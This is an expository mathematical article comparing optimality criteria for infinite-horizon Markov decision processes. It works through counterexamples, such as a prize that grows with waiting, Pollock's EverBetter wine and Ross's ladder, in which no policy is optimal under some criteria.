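# Optimality criteria for infinite-horizon decision processes, and the cases where no policy is optimal

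## Decision processes that never end and the ways to rank policies in them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker, or agent, who acts repeatedly in a partly random world. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with known probabilities. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. It is now also used in healthcare, finance and game playing, and it is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Many of these problems have no natural last step, so the horizon is infinite. Researchers have proposed several optimality criteria for ranking policies, or ways of acting, in such problems. The criteria do not always agree, and under some of them certain processes have no optimal policy.

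### The model and its policies

A courier has one van, which is either working or broken. While the van works, the courier can drive gently, which earns 2 a day and never damages it, or drive hard, which earns 3 a day but leaves it broken the next morning with probability 1/2. When the van is broken, the courier spends the day repairing it and earns nothing, and it works again the next day. This is a complete Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there.

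A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, such as always driving hard when the van works. A time-dependent policy, which many authors call Markovian, may also use the date, such as driving gently for thirty days and hard from then on. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, as when the courier drives hard until the third breakdown and gently ever after. Any of these can be randomised, for instance by having the courier toss a coin each morning; a policy without randomisation is deterministic, or pure. Game theorists tend to write "strategy" instead of "policy".

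A policy's reward stream is the sequence of expected rewards it gives at each step from a fixed starting state. If the van starts out working, gentle driving gives a stream of 2, 2, 2 and so on. Under hard driving, the probability that the van works is 1 on the first day, 1/2 on the second, 3/4 on the third and 5/8 on the fourth, and it approaches 2/3. The expected reward each day is three times that probability, so the stream is 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Comparing two policies means comparing their streams, and an optimal policy must be best from every starting state.

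### Why the plain total fails

The sum of rewards, the obvious score for a stream, cannot always rank two streams. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both add up to infinity, although anybody would take the second. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, take the strict view that two infinite totals cannot be compared. This also applies to the courier's two policies. Economists had the same problem comparing consumption paths over endless generations. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* traces one of the best-known remedies, the overtaking criterion, to 1965 papers by Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, with a refinement by David Gale in 1967.

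Policies can be ranked by their plain total reward when the running totals converge to a finite number. Suppose the courier also pays 2 a day for parking. Gentle driving now yields 0, 0, 0, …, with total 0, and hard driving yields 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, …, with total 2/3. Totals also converge in processes that eventually reach a state with no further rewards. In other processes, they may grow without bound or never settle, as with 1, −1, 1, −1, …, whose running totals alternate between 1 and 0.

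### The criteria

Let u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …) be the stream of the policy being evaluated and v the stream of a rival. Let U(T) and V(T) be their totals after T steps, and let D(u, γ) be the discounted sum of u with discount factor γ, a number below 1. "Lim inf" is the lower limit, the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to, however far out one looks. Limits are taken as T goes to infinity unless otherwise noted in the table.

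| Criterion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total reward | lim U(T) | Add up all rewards at full weight. |
| Discounted sum | D(u, γ) = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … | Add up the rewards after multiplying the weight by γ for each step of delay. |
| Average reward, or gain | lim inf U(T)/T | Take the long-run reward per step. |
| Catching up | lim inf [U(T) − V(T)] ≥ 0 | Any shortfall of u's running total against v's vanishes in the limit. |
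| Overtaking | lim inf [U(T) − V(T)] > 0 | The running total of u ends up ahead of v's by a margin that does not vanish. |
| Average overtaking | lim inf of the mean of U(t) − V(t) over t = 1, …, T, ≥ 0 | The lead of u over v, averaged over time, does not end up negative. |
| 1-optimality | lim inf, as γ → 1, of [D(u, γ) − D(v, γ)] ≥ 0 | Any shortfall of u's discounted sum vanishes as γ rises to 1. |
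| Blackwell optimality | For some γ₀ < 1, D(u, γ) ≥ D(v, γ) for every rival v and every γ from γ₀ up to 1 | One policy has the best discounted sum for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. |

If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, discounting keeps every sum finite, with absolute value at most M/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, gentle driving is worth 20 and hard driving about 20.69. Sometimes γ describes a feature of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher name two such cases, a preference for early rewards, with (1 − γ)/γ as the interest rate, and a constant chance 1 − γ that the process stops after any given step. In the second case, γ = 0.99 describes a process that lasts 100 steps on average. In other problems γ has no such meaning, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that practitioners then use it to make the algorithm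 converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. The ranking of policies may then depend on a value of γ that nothing in the problem determines.

Average reward needs no discount factor, but rewards earned over any finite period don't affect it. Both of the courier's policies average 2 a day, so the criterion ranks them equally. A courier who earned nothing for ten years before starting to drive gently would also average 2.

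The formula uses the lower limit because the averages may not converge. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives a simple example, a process with one state and two actions that pay 0 and 1. Suppose the agent collects 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on in blocks that double in length. The average is 1 after the first step, 1/3 after the third, 5/7 after the seventh and 1/3 again after the fifteenth, and it keeps swinging between 1/3 and roughly 2/3 forever. The lower limit, 1/3, is the cautious choice, since the average never falls below it. Some authors use the upper limit instead, which here is 2/3. For stationary policies in a finite process, the averages do converge, so the choice makes no difference.

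For a stationary policy the average and the discounted sum are closely related. Dewanto and Gallagher reproduce an expansion that goes back to David Blackwell's work of 1962, in which the discounted sum equals

gain/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The bias is the total reward, positive or negative, that remains after subtracting the gain at every step. In the courier example, gentle driving has the discounted sum 2/(1 − γ), so its bias is 0. Hard driving has 2/(1 − γ) + 2/(2 + γ), and since the second term tends to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, its bias is 2/3. In this limit, the gain term 2/(1 − γ) dominates both sums. It is the same for both policies, so the average reward cannot separate them, but finer criteria can.

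Catching up and overtaking compare running totals directly. Hard driving leads gentle driving by 1 after one day, 1/2 after two, 3/4 after three and 5/8 after four, and the lead converges to 2/3. Hard driving therefore overtakes gentle driving, and gentle driving does not catch up. The total, the discounted sum and the average score policies individually, but these two relations only compare streams in pairs, and they leave some pairs unranked.

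*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) describes average reward as unselective and the overtaking criterion as overselective. Average overtaking and 1-optimality lie between the two. They take the courier's 2/3 into account, and because they smooth out swings, they can also rank reward streams whose running totals oscillate forever. In processes with finitely many states and actions, average overtaking and 1-optimality select the same policies.

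Blackwell optimality is slightly stronger than 1-optimality because it requires a policy to be optimal at every γ near 1, not only in the limit. Hard driving meets this requirement because its advantage, 2/(2 + γ), is positive at every discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. The converse is false, since gentle driving is average-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal.

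### One name for several criteria

Terms for criteria that compare running totals vary between papers, so a reader has to check the formula each time. Jonsson calls a policy overtaking optimal if, against every rival, it satisfies the inequality that the table lists under catching up, with "≥ 0" rather than "> 0". Hernández-Lerma, in *Stochastic Control Systems with Long-Run Average Criteria*, treats "overtaking (or catching-up) optimality" as one notion. Roxin, who works with costs instead of rewards, distinguishes three. He calls a control overtaking optimal if, for each rival, there is a horizon from which its accumulated cost never exceeds the rival's, and uniformly overtaking optimal if the same horizon works for all rivals. He lists catching-up optimality separately. *Criteria of optimality in the infinite-time optimal control problem* (1984), a systematic comparison of such definitions,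 covered notions that had already appeared in the literature "sometimes with different names".

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) uses "overtakes" differently, for agents that want to reach a target state. One strategy overtakes another if its probability of having reached the target is strictly larger at every sufficiently long horizon, even if the margin shrinks to zero. The paper's example has one state besides the target, and actions that reach the target with probability 0, 1/2 or 7/8. One strategy always uses the action with probability 1/2, and the other cycles through 0, 7/8, 0. The steady strategy is ahead after one step (1/2 against 0) and behind after two (3/4 against 7/8), and the two are level at 7/8 after three. The pattern then repeats on a smaller scale, so neither strategy overtakes the other and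 the two are incomparable. The table's catching-up relation, applied to the probability of having reached the target, ranks them as equal, because both probabilities tend to 1, so the gap between them vanishes.

The finer criteria also have inconsistent names. According to Jonsson, 1-optimality is also called 0-discount optimality and bias optimality, and Blackwell called it near optimality, a phrase that now usually means something else.

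### Best and merely unbeaten

Even with an agreed relation for comparing streams, "optimal" can mean either that a policy is at least as good as every other policy or that no other policy is better. The two conditions coincide for ordinary numbers but differ when some streams cannot be compared. Suppose a process offers two policies whose running totals trade the lead forever, each time by the same fixed amount. Neither policy is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal in the first sense, but both are optimal in the second because neither is better than the other. Jonsson works through a process of this kind and observes that every policy in it is optimal in the second sense.

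Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, adopt the labels "outperform-all" and "not-outperformed" from earlier work for the two families of definitions. Their sporadic overtaking optimality and the overtaking optimality of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues both belong to the "not-outperformed" family. These weaker definitions make it easier for an optimal policy to exist but don't guarantee one, and Flesch and colleagues give examples with random transitions in which no policy qualifies. "Optimal" is also less informative under these definitions, because an agent who learns that a policy is optimal knows only that no alternative is definitely better, not that the policy is as good as the alternatives.

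### How an optimum can fail to exist

When a criterion scores policies, the value of a process is the supremum of the scores, the least number that no policy can exceed. Sometimes no policy attains this value, even in a process with only three states, as an example adapted from Grand-Clément and colleagues shows. Their paper is about robust decision processes, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set to make the average reward low. Here the signs are reversed, and an agent makes the choice to get a high average. In a waiting state that gives reward 0, the agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and leaves with probability α at each step. On leaving, it lands with probability 1 − α in a state that gives reward 1 forever and with probability α in a state that gives reward 0 forever. The average reward is 0.9 if α = 0.1 and 0.99 if α = 0.01. It approaches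 1 as α shrinks toward 0, but at α = 0 the agent never leaves and the average is 0. The value is therefore 1, and no α attains it.

The agent in that example has infinitely many actions. When there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal under the discounted, average and Blackwell criteria. This guarantee can also fail when there are infinitely many states. According to *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020), stationary policies and even history-dependent ones may then not attain the optimal value.

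A process can also lack an optimal policy because the relation does not rank two of its streams against each other. Under an "outperform-all" definition, one such pair is enough if no other stream beats either of them.

Blackwell optimality can also fail when the best policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1. One policy may be best at γ = 0.9 and a different one at 0.99, with another change before 0.999, and so on without end. Each discount factor then has an optimal policy, but no policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a robust process with finitely many states whose discounted values oscillate this way. This cannot happen in ordinary finite processes, which always have a Blackwell-optimal policy, as Blackwell proved in 1962.

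When the value is finite but no policy attains it, the usual fallback is near-optimality. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its score is at most ε below the value, where ε is a positive margin chosen beforehand. Such policies exist for every ε because the value is the least upper bound of the policies' scores. In the waiting example, any α above 0 and up to 0.01 is within 0.01 of the value. Optimal and near-optimal behaviour may require different kinds of policy, and Mayr and Munday (2023) use the term strategy complexity for the type of strategy that an objective requires in either case. Blackwell optimality can be relaxed in the same way, so that a policy has to stay within ε per step of the best for every γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, in robust processes where the adversary's options for each state-action pair are independent of those for the others,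 a single stationary policy can meet this standard for all ε at once, even when no Blackwell-optimal policy exists. If the value is infinite, near-optimality does not help, because a policy with a finite score is infinitely far below it.

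## A one-off prize that grows the longer the agent waits

A process can lack an optimal policy even if the agent has only two actions, nothing is random and no reward exceeds 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example. At each step the agent either waits, which gives no reward, or acts. If it first acts at step k, it receives a prize of (k−1)/k and no further rewards. The prize is 0 at step 1, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. It rises at every step but never reaches 1, and an agent that never acts gets nothing.

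Because the prize depends on when the agent acts, the process needs a separate state for every step, so the guarantees for finite processes do not apply. Each deterministic policy either acts at a particular step or never acts. A randomised policy chooses among these deterministic policies at random, and its score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

### The best date under discounting

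Let a prize at step k have weight γ^k. (The discounted sum u₁ + γu₂ + … gives it weight γ^(k−1), but the missing factor γ is the same for every date and does not affect the ranking.) Acting at step k is then worth γ^k (k−1)/k. Dividing the worth of acting at step k+1 by the worth of acting at step k gives

γ · [k/(k+1)] · [k/(k−1)] = γk²/(k²−1).

Waiting one more step is better if this ratio is above 1, which means γk² > k² − 1, or k² < 1/(1−γ). At step 1 the prize is 0 and the ratio is undefined, but waiting is still better. The inequality holds up to some step and fails from then on, so the best step to take the prize is the first k with k² at least 1/(1−γ). If the two are equal, steps k and k+1 tie.

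| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Best step | Prize | Discounted worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 9/10 or 10/11 | 0.814 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 31/32 | 0.938 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 99/100 or 100/101 | 0.980 |

Direct calculation confirms the first row. At γ = 0.9, acting is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5.

The best step at which to take the prize is roughly 1/√(1−γ), which is early for a patient agent. Hutter measures an agent's effective horizon by the number of steps that carry half of the remaining discount weight. At γ = 0.999 that is about 693 steps, yet the agent acts at step 32 because the prize grows more and more slowly. Waiting from step 32 to step 33 adds only 0.00095 to the prize, while the extra step of discounting takes away 0.00097.

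Uncertainty about when the process will end can make it best to act much earlier. An agent that knows it will live for exactly 100 steps, and does not discount, waits until step 100 and collects 0.99. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping after every step also lives for 100 steps on average, but it should act at step 10 or 11, as in the table's row for γ = 0.99.

An optimal date exists for every γ below 1 because the prize is bounded. At γ = 0.9, acting at step 4 gives the agent a discounted prize of 0.492. From step 7 on, the discount weight is at most 0.478 and the prize is below 1, so acting then is worth less than acting at step 4. One of the first six steps must therefore be optimal.

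### The other criteria

Step k is the best time to take the prize when γ lies between 1 − 1/(k−1)² and 1 − 1/k². This range is 0.889 to 0.9375 for step 4 and 0.99896 to 0.99902 for step 32. Every step stops being best before γ reaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. The best policy can keep changing because there are infinitely many steps to choose from.

Under undiscounted total reward, acting at step k earns (k−1)/k, so the supremum over all policies is 1. No choice of k attains it, and neither does choosing k at random, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

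Overtaking has the same difficulty. Acting at step k+1 instead of step k raises the running total by 1/(k(k+1)) from step k+1 onwards. Acting at any step is therefore worse than acting one step later, and never acting is worse than acting at any step from step 2 on. Weakening the requirement from "at least as good as every rival" to "no rival is better" does not help, because every policy has a rival that overtakes it. Average overtaking and 1-optimality give the same ranking, since each policy's running total settles at a fixed number.

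Under average reward, every policy is optimal, including never acting. No policy collects more than 1 in total, so the average after T steps is at most 1/T, which tends to 0. A reward paid at every step after acting, instead of a single prize, would affect the average. The bias distinguishes the policies again, but because the gain is 0, the bias equals the total reward, which has no maximum.

### Why immortal agents are lazy

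The limit of the optimal policies as γ approaches 1 is a bad policy for a perfectly patient agent. Every optimal agent with γ above 0.9996 waits at step 50, because 50² is then less than 1/(1−γ). The same is true of any other step once γ is high enough, so the limit is to wait at every step. The optimal agents' prizes rise from 3/4 to 9/10 to 31/32 and approach 1, but an agent that follows the limit policy collects 0, and only acting at step 1 is equally bad.

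The limit fails because two policies can agree for a very long time and still have very different totals. For 999,999 steps, a policy that acts at step 1,000,000 behaves the same as one that never acts, but it then collects almost the full prize. A fixed γ below 1 would give such a late prize almost no weight, so policies that agree for a long time would have nearly equal scores. Without discounting, the late prize keeps its full weight, but the limiting policy never acts and so never collects it.

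Hutter reaches the same policy in a different way. He considers an agent that lives for m steps, which does best to claim the prize at step m. As m grows without bound, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never claims the prize. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so that its horizon moves forward with time, can go wrong in a similar way.

Hutter describes this behaviour with the phrase "Immortal agents are lazy". He had used it earlier in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which presents AIXI, a mathematical model of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. In the example there, √l consecutive days of work entitle the agent to l days of holiday. A day of work gives reward 0 and a day of holiday gives 1. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. If it lives for 10,100 days,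 it should work for 100 days and then take 10,000 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn an average of only two thirds of a point per day. As the lifespan goes to infinity, so does the opening period of work, and the immortal agent works forever for a total of 0. The word "lazy" suits the agent that never collects the prize better than it suits this one, which never takes a day off.

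The holiday example does have a good solution under average reward. The agent can work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has worked for 55 days and rested for 385, an average reward of 0.875 per day. The average tends to 1, the most any policy can achieve, so the trouble comes from taking the limit of the finite plans. Average reward doesn't help with the single prize, because every policy averages 0.

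Hutter did not settle how long a lifespan to give AIXI. He suggested that a sufficiently large finite number might do, and conjectured that an infinite one would work in environments that satisfy a certain separability condition, which his holiday example may violate. In the 2006 paper he recommends a different kind of discounting, in which step k has a weight such as 1/(k(k+1)). The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, and nobody has to choose a γ. Applied to the growing prize, this scheme gives a best time to act, but a very early one. Acting at step 2 is worth 1/12 and acting at step 3 only 1/18, so the agent acts at step 2 and takes a prize of 1/2. The weights fall steeply at the start, so the agent acts before its horizon has grown much.

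### A prize that keeps pace with the discount

Discounting gave an optimal date because a bounded prize cannot make up for γ^k forever. A prize that grows geometrically can. Suppose that acting at step k pays g^k, where g is above 1, so that the discounted worth is (γg)^k. With γ = 0.9 there are three possibilities:

- If the prize grows by 10% per step, γg is 0.99 and the agent should act immediately.
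- If it grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11% per step, every date is worth exactly 1 and all dates are optimal.
- If it grows by 20% per step, γg is 1.08 and each date is worth more than the one before, without limit.

No date is best in the third case, but a randomised policy can have an infinite expected score. Suppose that the agent, if it is still waiting, acts with probability 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Its overall probabilities of acting at the first three opportunities are then 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These probabilities shrink far more slowly than the prize grows, so the expected discounted reward is infinite. If infinite scores are allowed, this policy is optimal.

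Cyrus Derman had given an example with unbounded costs in which no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Hordijk and Tijms (1972) point out in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* that a randomised rule in his example achieves an expected cost of minus infinity and is therefore optimal. They wanted a process in which no rule of any kind is optimal.

Their process has states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i the agent can move on to state i+1 for free, or stop. Stopping has a negative cost, which amounts to an income of (1 − 1/i)γ^(−i), and nothing happens afterwards. This is Hutter's prize multiplied by a factor that exactly cancels the discount. An agent that starts in state 1 and stops in state n does so after n−1 steps, so its discounted income is

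γ^(n−1) · (1 − 1/n) · γ^(−n) = (1 − 1/n)/γ.

At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for stopping in state n is 1.0 for n = 10 and 1.1 for n = 100, and it approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11, as n grows. The undiscounted reward grows from about 2.6 in state 10 to about 37,000 in state 100.

To show that history-dependent and randomised policies also earn less than 1/γ, Hordijk and Tijms first use an earlier result by Derman and Ralph Strauch to replace any history-dependent rule with one that depends only on the date and the present state. The new rule amounts to a probability of stopping in each state. Its expected income is 1/γ times a weighted average of the factors 1 − 1/n, which are all below 1, so the income is below 1/γ. Randomising cannot help here because the discounted payments, unlike those in the 20% case, are bounded.

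The example depends on unbounded rewards. If rewards are bounded and each state offers finitely many actions, a discounted process with countably many states always has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, as Hordijk and Tijms note. Discounting therefore prevents endless postponement only when the reward grows too slowly to offset it.

### Pollock's wine

Philosophers know the same problem from a puzzle that John Pollock published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. The puzzle is when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever. An owner who knows the date of their death can wait until the last day, as Hutter's agent with a lifespan of m does. An immortal owner can always get a better glass by waiting another day, but one who keeps waiting for that reason will never drink the wine.

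The puzzle matters to philosophers because it casts doubt on a basic principle of rational choice, that one should not choose an option when a better one is available. Whatever date the owner chooses, a later one is better, and never drinking is worse than drinking on any date. If the principle has no exceptions, everything the owner can do is irrational.

Chrisoula Andreou rejects this kind of conclusion in *Can Every Option Be Rationally Impermissible?* (2019). According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'EverBetter wine'*, she argues that an agent's options cannot all be impermissible unless the agent is at fault or the consequences of the options are ambiguous. If she is right, the principle has exceptions, and the immortal owner may rationally drink the wine on some date even though a later date would be better.

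Pollock later gave up the requirement that a rational plan be optimal, though his argument concerns plans that can always be extended. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first uses fewer resources, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that. An agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful task, so almost no plan is optimal. A theory that permits only optimal plans would then permit hardly any, which Pollock calls absurd. He proposes that agents compare a new plan with the options they have at hand, or with doing nothing if they have only one plan.

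By this standard, the owner may adopt a plan to drink the wine in ten years, because that is better than never drinking it. But a plan to wait eleven years is better still, and an owner who keeps switching to better plans never opens the bottle. Settling for a plan that is not optimal therefore works only if the owner also stops looking for better ones.

### Good dates without a best one

In Hutter's example, acting at step k falls short of the value by 1/k, so with a margin of 0.01, acting at any step from 100 on is near-optimal. Acting at step 2 falls short by 1/2 and never acting falls short by 1, so neither is near-optimal. A near-optimal policy here can be as simple as acting at a fixed step, but this is not true of every process with infinitely many states. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that near-optimal strategies can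 require infinite memory in such processes, and that optimal strategies may not exist even if the agent only wants to reach a target state. Hutter's example can be changed to show the lack of an optimal strategy by having the action at step k reach the target with probability (k−1)/k and otherwise fail for good. The agent can then make the probability of success as close to 1 as it wants, but never equal to 1.

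Near-optimality does not determine which date to choose. Every date from step 100 on is within 0.01 of the value, but step 101 is still better than step 100. Reducing the margin to 0.001 only moves the first acceptable date to step 1,000, and there is no smallest positive margin. If a wine's quality rises without limit, no date is near-optimal, because the value is infinite.

The agent can choose when to act if waiting has a penalty that the model left out. Suppose each step of waiting subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total reward. Waiting from step 9 to step 10 adds 1/90 to the prize, slightly more than the penalty, but waiting until step 11 adds only 1/110. The agent should act at step 10. If the penalty is 0.0001 per step, it should act at step 100.

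## A wage that rises with every further step of training

Average reward could not distinguish one date from another in the last example because a one-time prize adds nothing to a long-run average, but a wage earned at every step does affect it. Suppose an agent starts at level 1 of some skill. At level i it can train, which earns nothing and takes it to level i+1, or work, which earns 1 − 1/i. The wage is 0 at level 1, 0.9 at level 10 and 0.99 at level 100. Whether an average-optimal policy exists depends on whether the agent can return to training after it starts working.

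### Work that rules out further training

Suppose first that starting work is irreversible. An agent that starts at level i earns a wage of 1 − 1/i forever. This is also its long-run average, because the i − 1 steps of training do not affect that average. The value is 1, but, as with the prize, an agent cannot attain it by starting at a fixed level or at one chosen at random. An agent that trains forever averages 0, so no policy is average-optimal.

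Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, credits an example of this kind to Ashok Maitra's 1964 doctoral thesis. Each step of delay costs 1, and stopping in state i fixes a cost for every later step, which decreases toward 0 as i increases. If that final cost is 1/i and rewards are 1 minus the cost, this is the wage process, apart from one extra step on stopping. The example answered Derman's question of whether average cost has the same guarantee as discounting when costs are bounded and each state has finitely many actions.

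The finer criteria do not produce an optimal policy. An agent that trains once more at level i gives up a wage of 1 − 1/i and gains 1/(i(i+1)) at every later step, so it breaks even after i² − 1 steps of work, or 99 steps at level 10. Since the process never ends, the gain always exceeds the lost wage eventually, and starting work at any level is worse under overtaking than starting one level higher. Discounting does give a best level, which is the same as the best step for claiming the growing prize (10 or 11 at γ = 0.99). This level rises without limit as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

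### Alternating work and training

Now suppose that the agent can return to training whenever it likes and that working leaves its level unchanged. The option to return makes no difference under a deterministic stationary policy, because the agent takes the same action every time it is at a given level. Once it works at level i, it works there forever, so its average reward is still 1 − 1/i, or 0 if it never works.

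An agent that counts how many times it has worked at its current level can do better by working i times at level i and then training once. The phase at level i lasts i + 1 steps and earns i(1 − 1/i) = i − 1. After n phases the agent has earned n(n−1)/2 in n(n+3)/2 steps, an average of (n−1)/(n+3) per step.

| Phases completed | Steps | Total reward | Average in the last phase | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
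| 10 | 65 | 45 | 0.818 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 4,950 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 501,500 | 499,500 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Between the ends of phases n and n+1 the average never falls below n(n−1)/((n+1)(n+4)), which also tends to 1. The long-run average is therefore 1, and no policy can exceed it because every reward is below 1. The long-run average would be the same for any number of working steps per phase that grows without bound. An agent that worked nine times at every level would spend a tenth of its time training and average 0.9.

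Ross described this process in 1967 in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, with costs instead of rewards, and found a second optimal policy that needs no counting. Under this policy, the agent at level i works with probability i/(i+1) and trains with probability 1/(i+1), so it works i times there on average. Its expected reward at level i is (i−1)/(i+1) per step. Since it eventually leaves every level, its expected reward per step tends to 1. An optimal policy for this process must count or randomise, but it need not do both.

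Version two still has no optimal policy under the overtaking criterion. Suppose the agent trains at the start of a phase instead of the end, so it works i times at level i+1 rather than level i. It earns 1/(i+1) more in the same number of steps and keeps that lead forever. Training earlier in this way improves any policy that works at some level before training there. A policy that permanently stops training is worse than one that trains once more, and a policy that never works is worse than either.

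### When randomising is not enough

Derman already knew that randomising could beat every deterministic stationary policy. In his example, put in terms of jobs, an agent in a pool receives post i with probability 2^(−i), say, and at each step can keep the post or return to the pool. Higher posts pay more, with wages that approach 1. A deterministic stationary policy either keeps the agent in some post forever or sends it back from every post, and in both cases the average reward is less than 1. Suppose instead that the agent leaves post i with probability 2^(−i) per step. It then stays for 2^i steps on average, so each post adds 2^(−i) · 2^i = 1 to the mean time between visits to the pool. That mean is infinite because there are infinitely many posts. The share of time the agent spends in the pool and in any finite set of posts therefore tends to zero, and its average reward is 1.

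Derman left open whether a policy that uses the date or the history could beat every stationary policy, including randomised ones. Fisher and Ross (1968) showed in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* that it can. Ross's report contains an example with the same property, which resembles climbing a ladder with infinitely many rungs.

From the ground or any rung, the agent can try to climb, which takes it to the next rung with probability 1/2 and to the ground otherwise. From rung i, it can instead settle, after which it falls to the ground with probability 2^(−i) per step. Each step that begins on the ground has cost 1, so the agent aims for long rounds between visits to the ground. The average cost of a stationary policy is 1 divided by the mean length of a round.

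If the agent plans to settle at rung i, climbing takes 2 − 2^(1−i) steps per round on average. The agent reaches the rung with probability 2^(−i) and then stays for 2^i steps on average, which adds 1 step to the mean round. The mean round therefore lasts 3 − 2^(1−i) steps, which is 2 for rung 1, 2.5 for rung 2 and 2.75 for rung 3. The average cost for these rungs is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.364, and it approaches 1/3 as i grows. An agent that never settles has a mean round of 2 steps and an average cost of 0.5. The mean round of a randomised stationary policy is a weighted average of these lengths, so it is below 3 steps and the average cost is above 1/3.

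A policy that uses the date can reach an average cost of 1/3, which Ross proves to be the minimum. The agent plans to settle at rung 1 for a long period, then at rung 2, and so on, with each period long enough for the average cost to approach its limit. Aiming one rung higher in every round would not reach 1/3, because the chance of reaching the planned rung would be 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. These chances add up to 1, so the agent would settle only about once over the infinite horizon, and its average cost would be 1/2.

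Randomising is enough in the wage example because the agent's level records its progress. On the ladder, each fall erases that record, so a stationary policy treats every round alike.

In other processes the agent may need to remember still more. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) concerns an agent that tries to maximise the probability that its realised long-run average reward is at least 0. The paper proves that near-optimal strategies can require both a count of the steps and a running total of the rewards, and that these two are enough.

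### A Blackwell-optimal policy with a lower average

In a finite process, every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards in which a Blackwell-optimal policy is not average-optimal.

This can happen in a simple process where the agent chooses at the start between two reward streams. One gives a reward of 0.4 at every step. The other is the earlier stream of 1s and 0s in blocks that double in length, whose average swings forever between 1/3 and roughly 2/3. The second stream requires infinitely many states to track the position within the blocks.

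Multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. The block stream's discounted average is about 0.520 at γ = 0.9 and 0.499 at γ = 0.99, and it stays within 0.01 of 1/2 as γ approaches 1. It is always above 0.4, so choosing the blocks is Blackwell-optimal. But the lower limit of the block stream's ordinary average is 1/3, so the steady stream has the higher average reward.

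The two averages differ because the ordinary one stops abruptly at step T, which may be the end of a long run of zeros, while discounting spreads its weight over several blocks. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, proves that as γ approaches 1, the discounted average reward cannot end up below the lower limit of the ordinary average. It can end up above it. So a Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal whenever its ordinary average converges. Under a stationary policy in a finite process, the average always converges. With infinitely many states, it may not, because a stationary policy may keep moving to new states.

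Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, shows that average overtaking can also select a policy that is not average-optimal. He gives fairly weak conditions under which both criteria imply average optimality, and stronger ones under which the two criteria agree.

Even the optimal values can differ between criteria. Suppose x steps of training earn the agent a wage of 1 for the next x steps and nothing afterwards. An agent that lives for n steps does best to train for half of them, which gives an average of 1/2. With discount factor γ, the discounted average is γ^x(1 − γ^x), which is at most 1/4 and is largest when γ^x is close to 1/2. The long-run average is 0 whatever the agent does. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin found a process with deterministic transitions in which these three values differ. According to *Blackwell Optimality in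 Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, their process has no near-optimal policy in Blackwell's sense once the margin is small enough.

### The optimality equation and its limit

Many of the conditions that guarantee an average-optimal stationary policy start from the optimality equation. For average reward it has the form

g + h(i) = the largest value, over the actions in state i, of reward + expected h(next state),

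where g is the gain and h(i) is the relative value of state i. Derman proved that if the equation has a bounded solution, the policy that picks a maximising action in each state is average-optimal and has average g.

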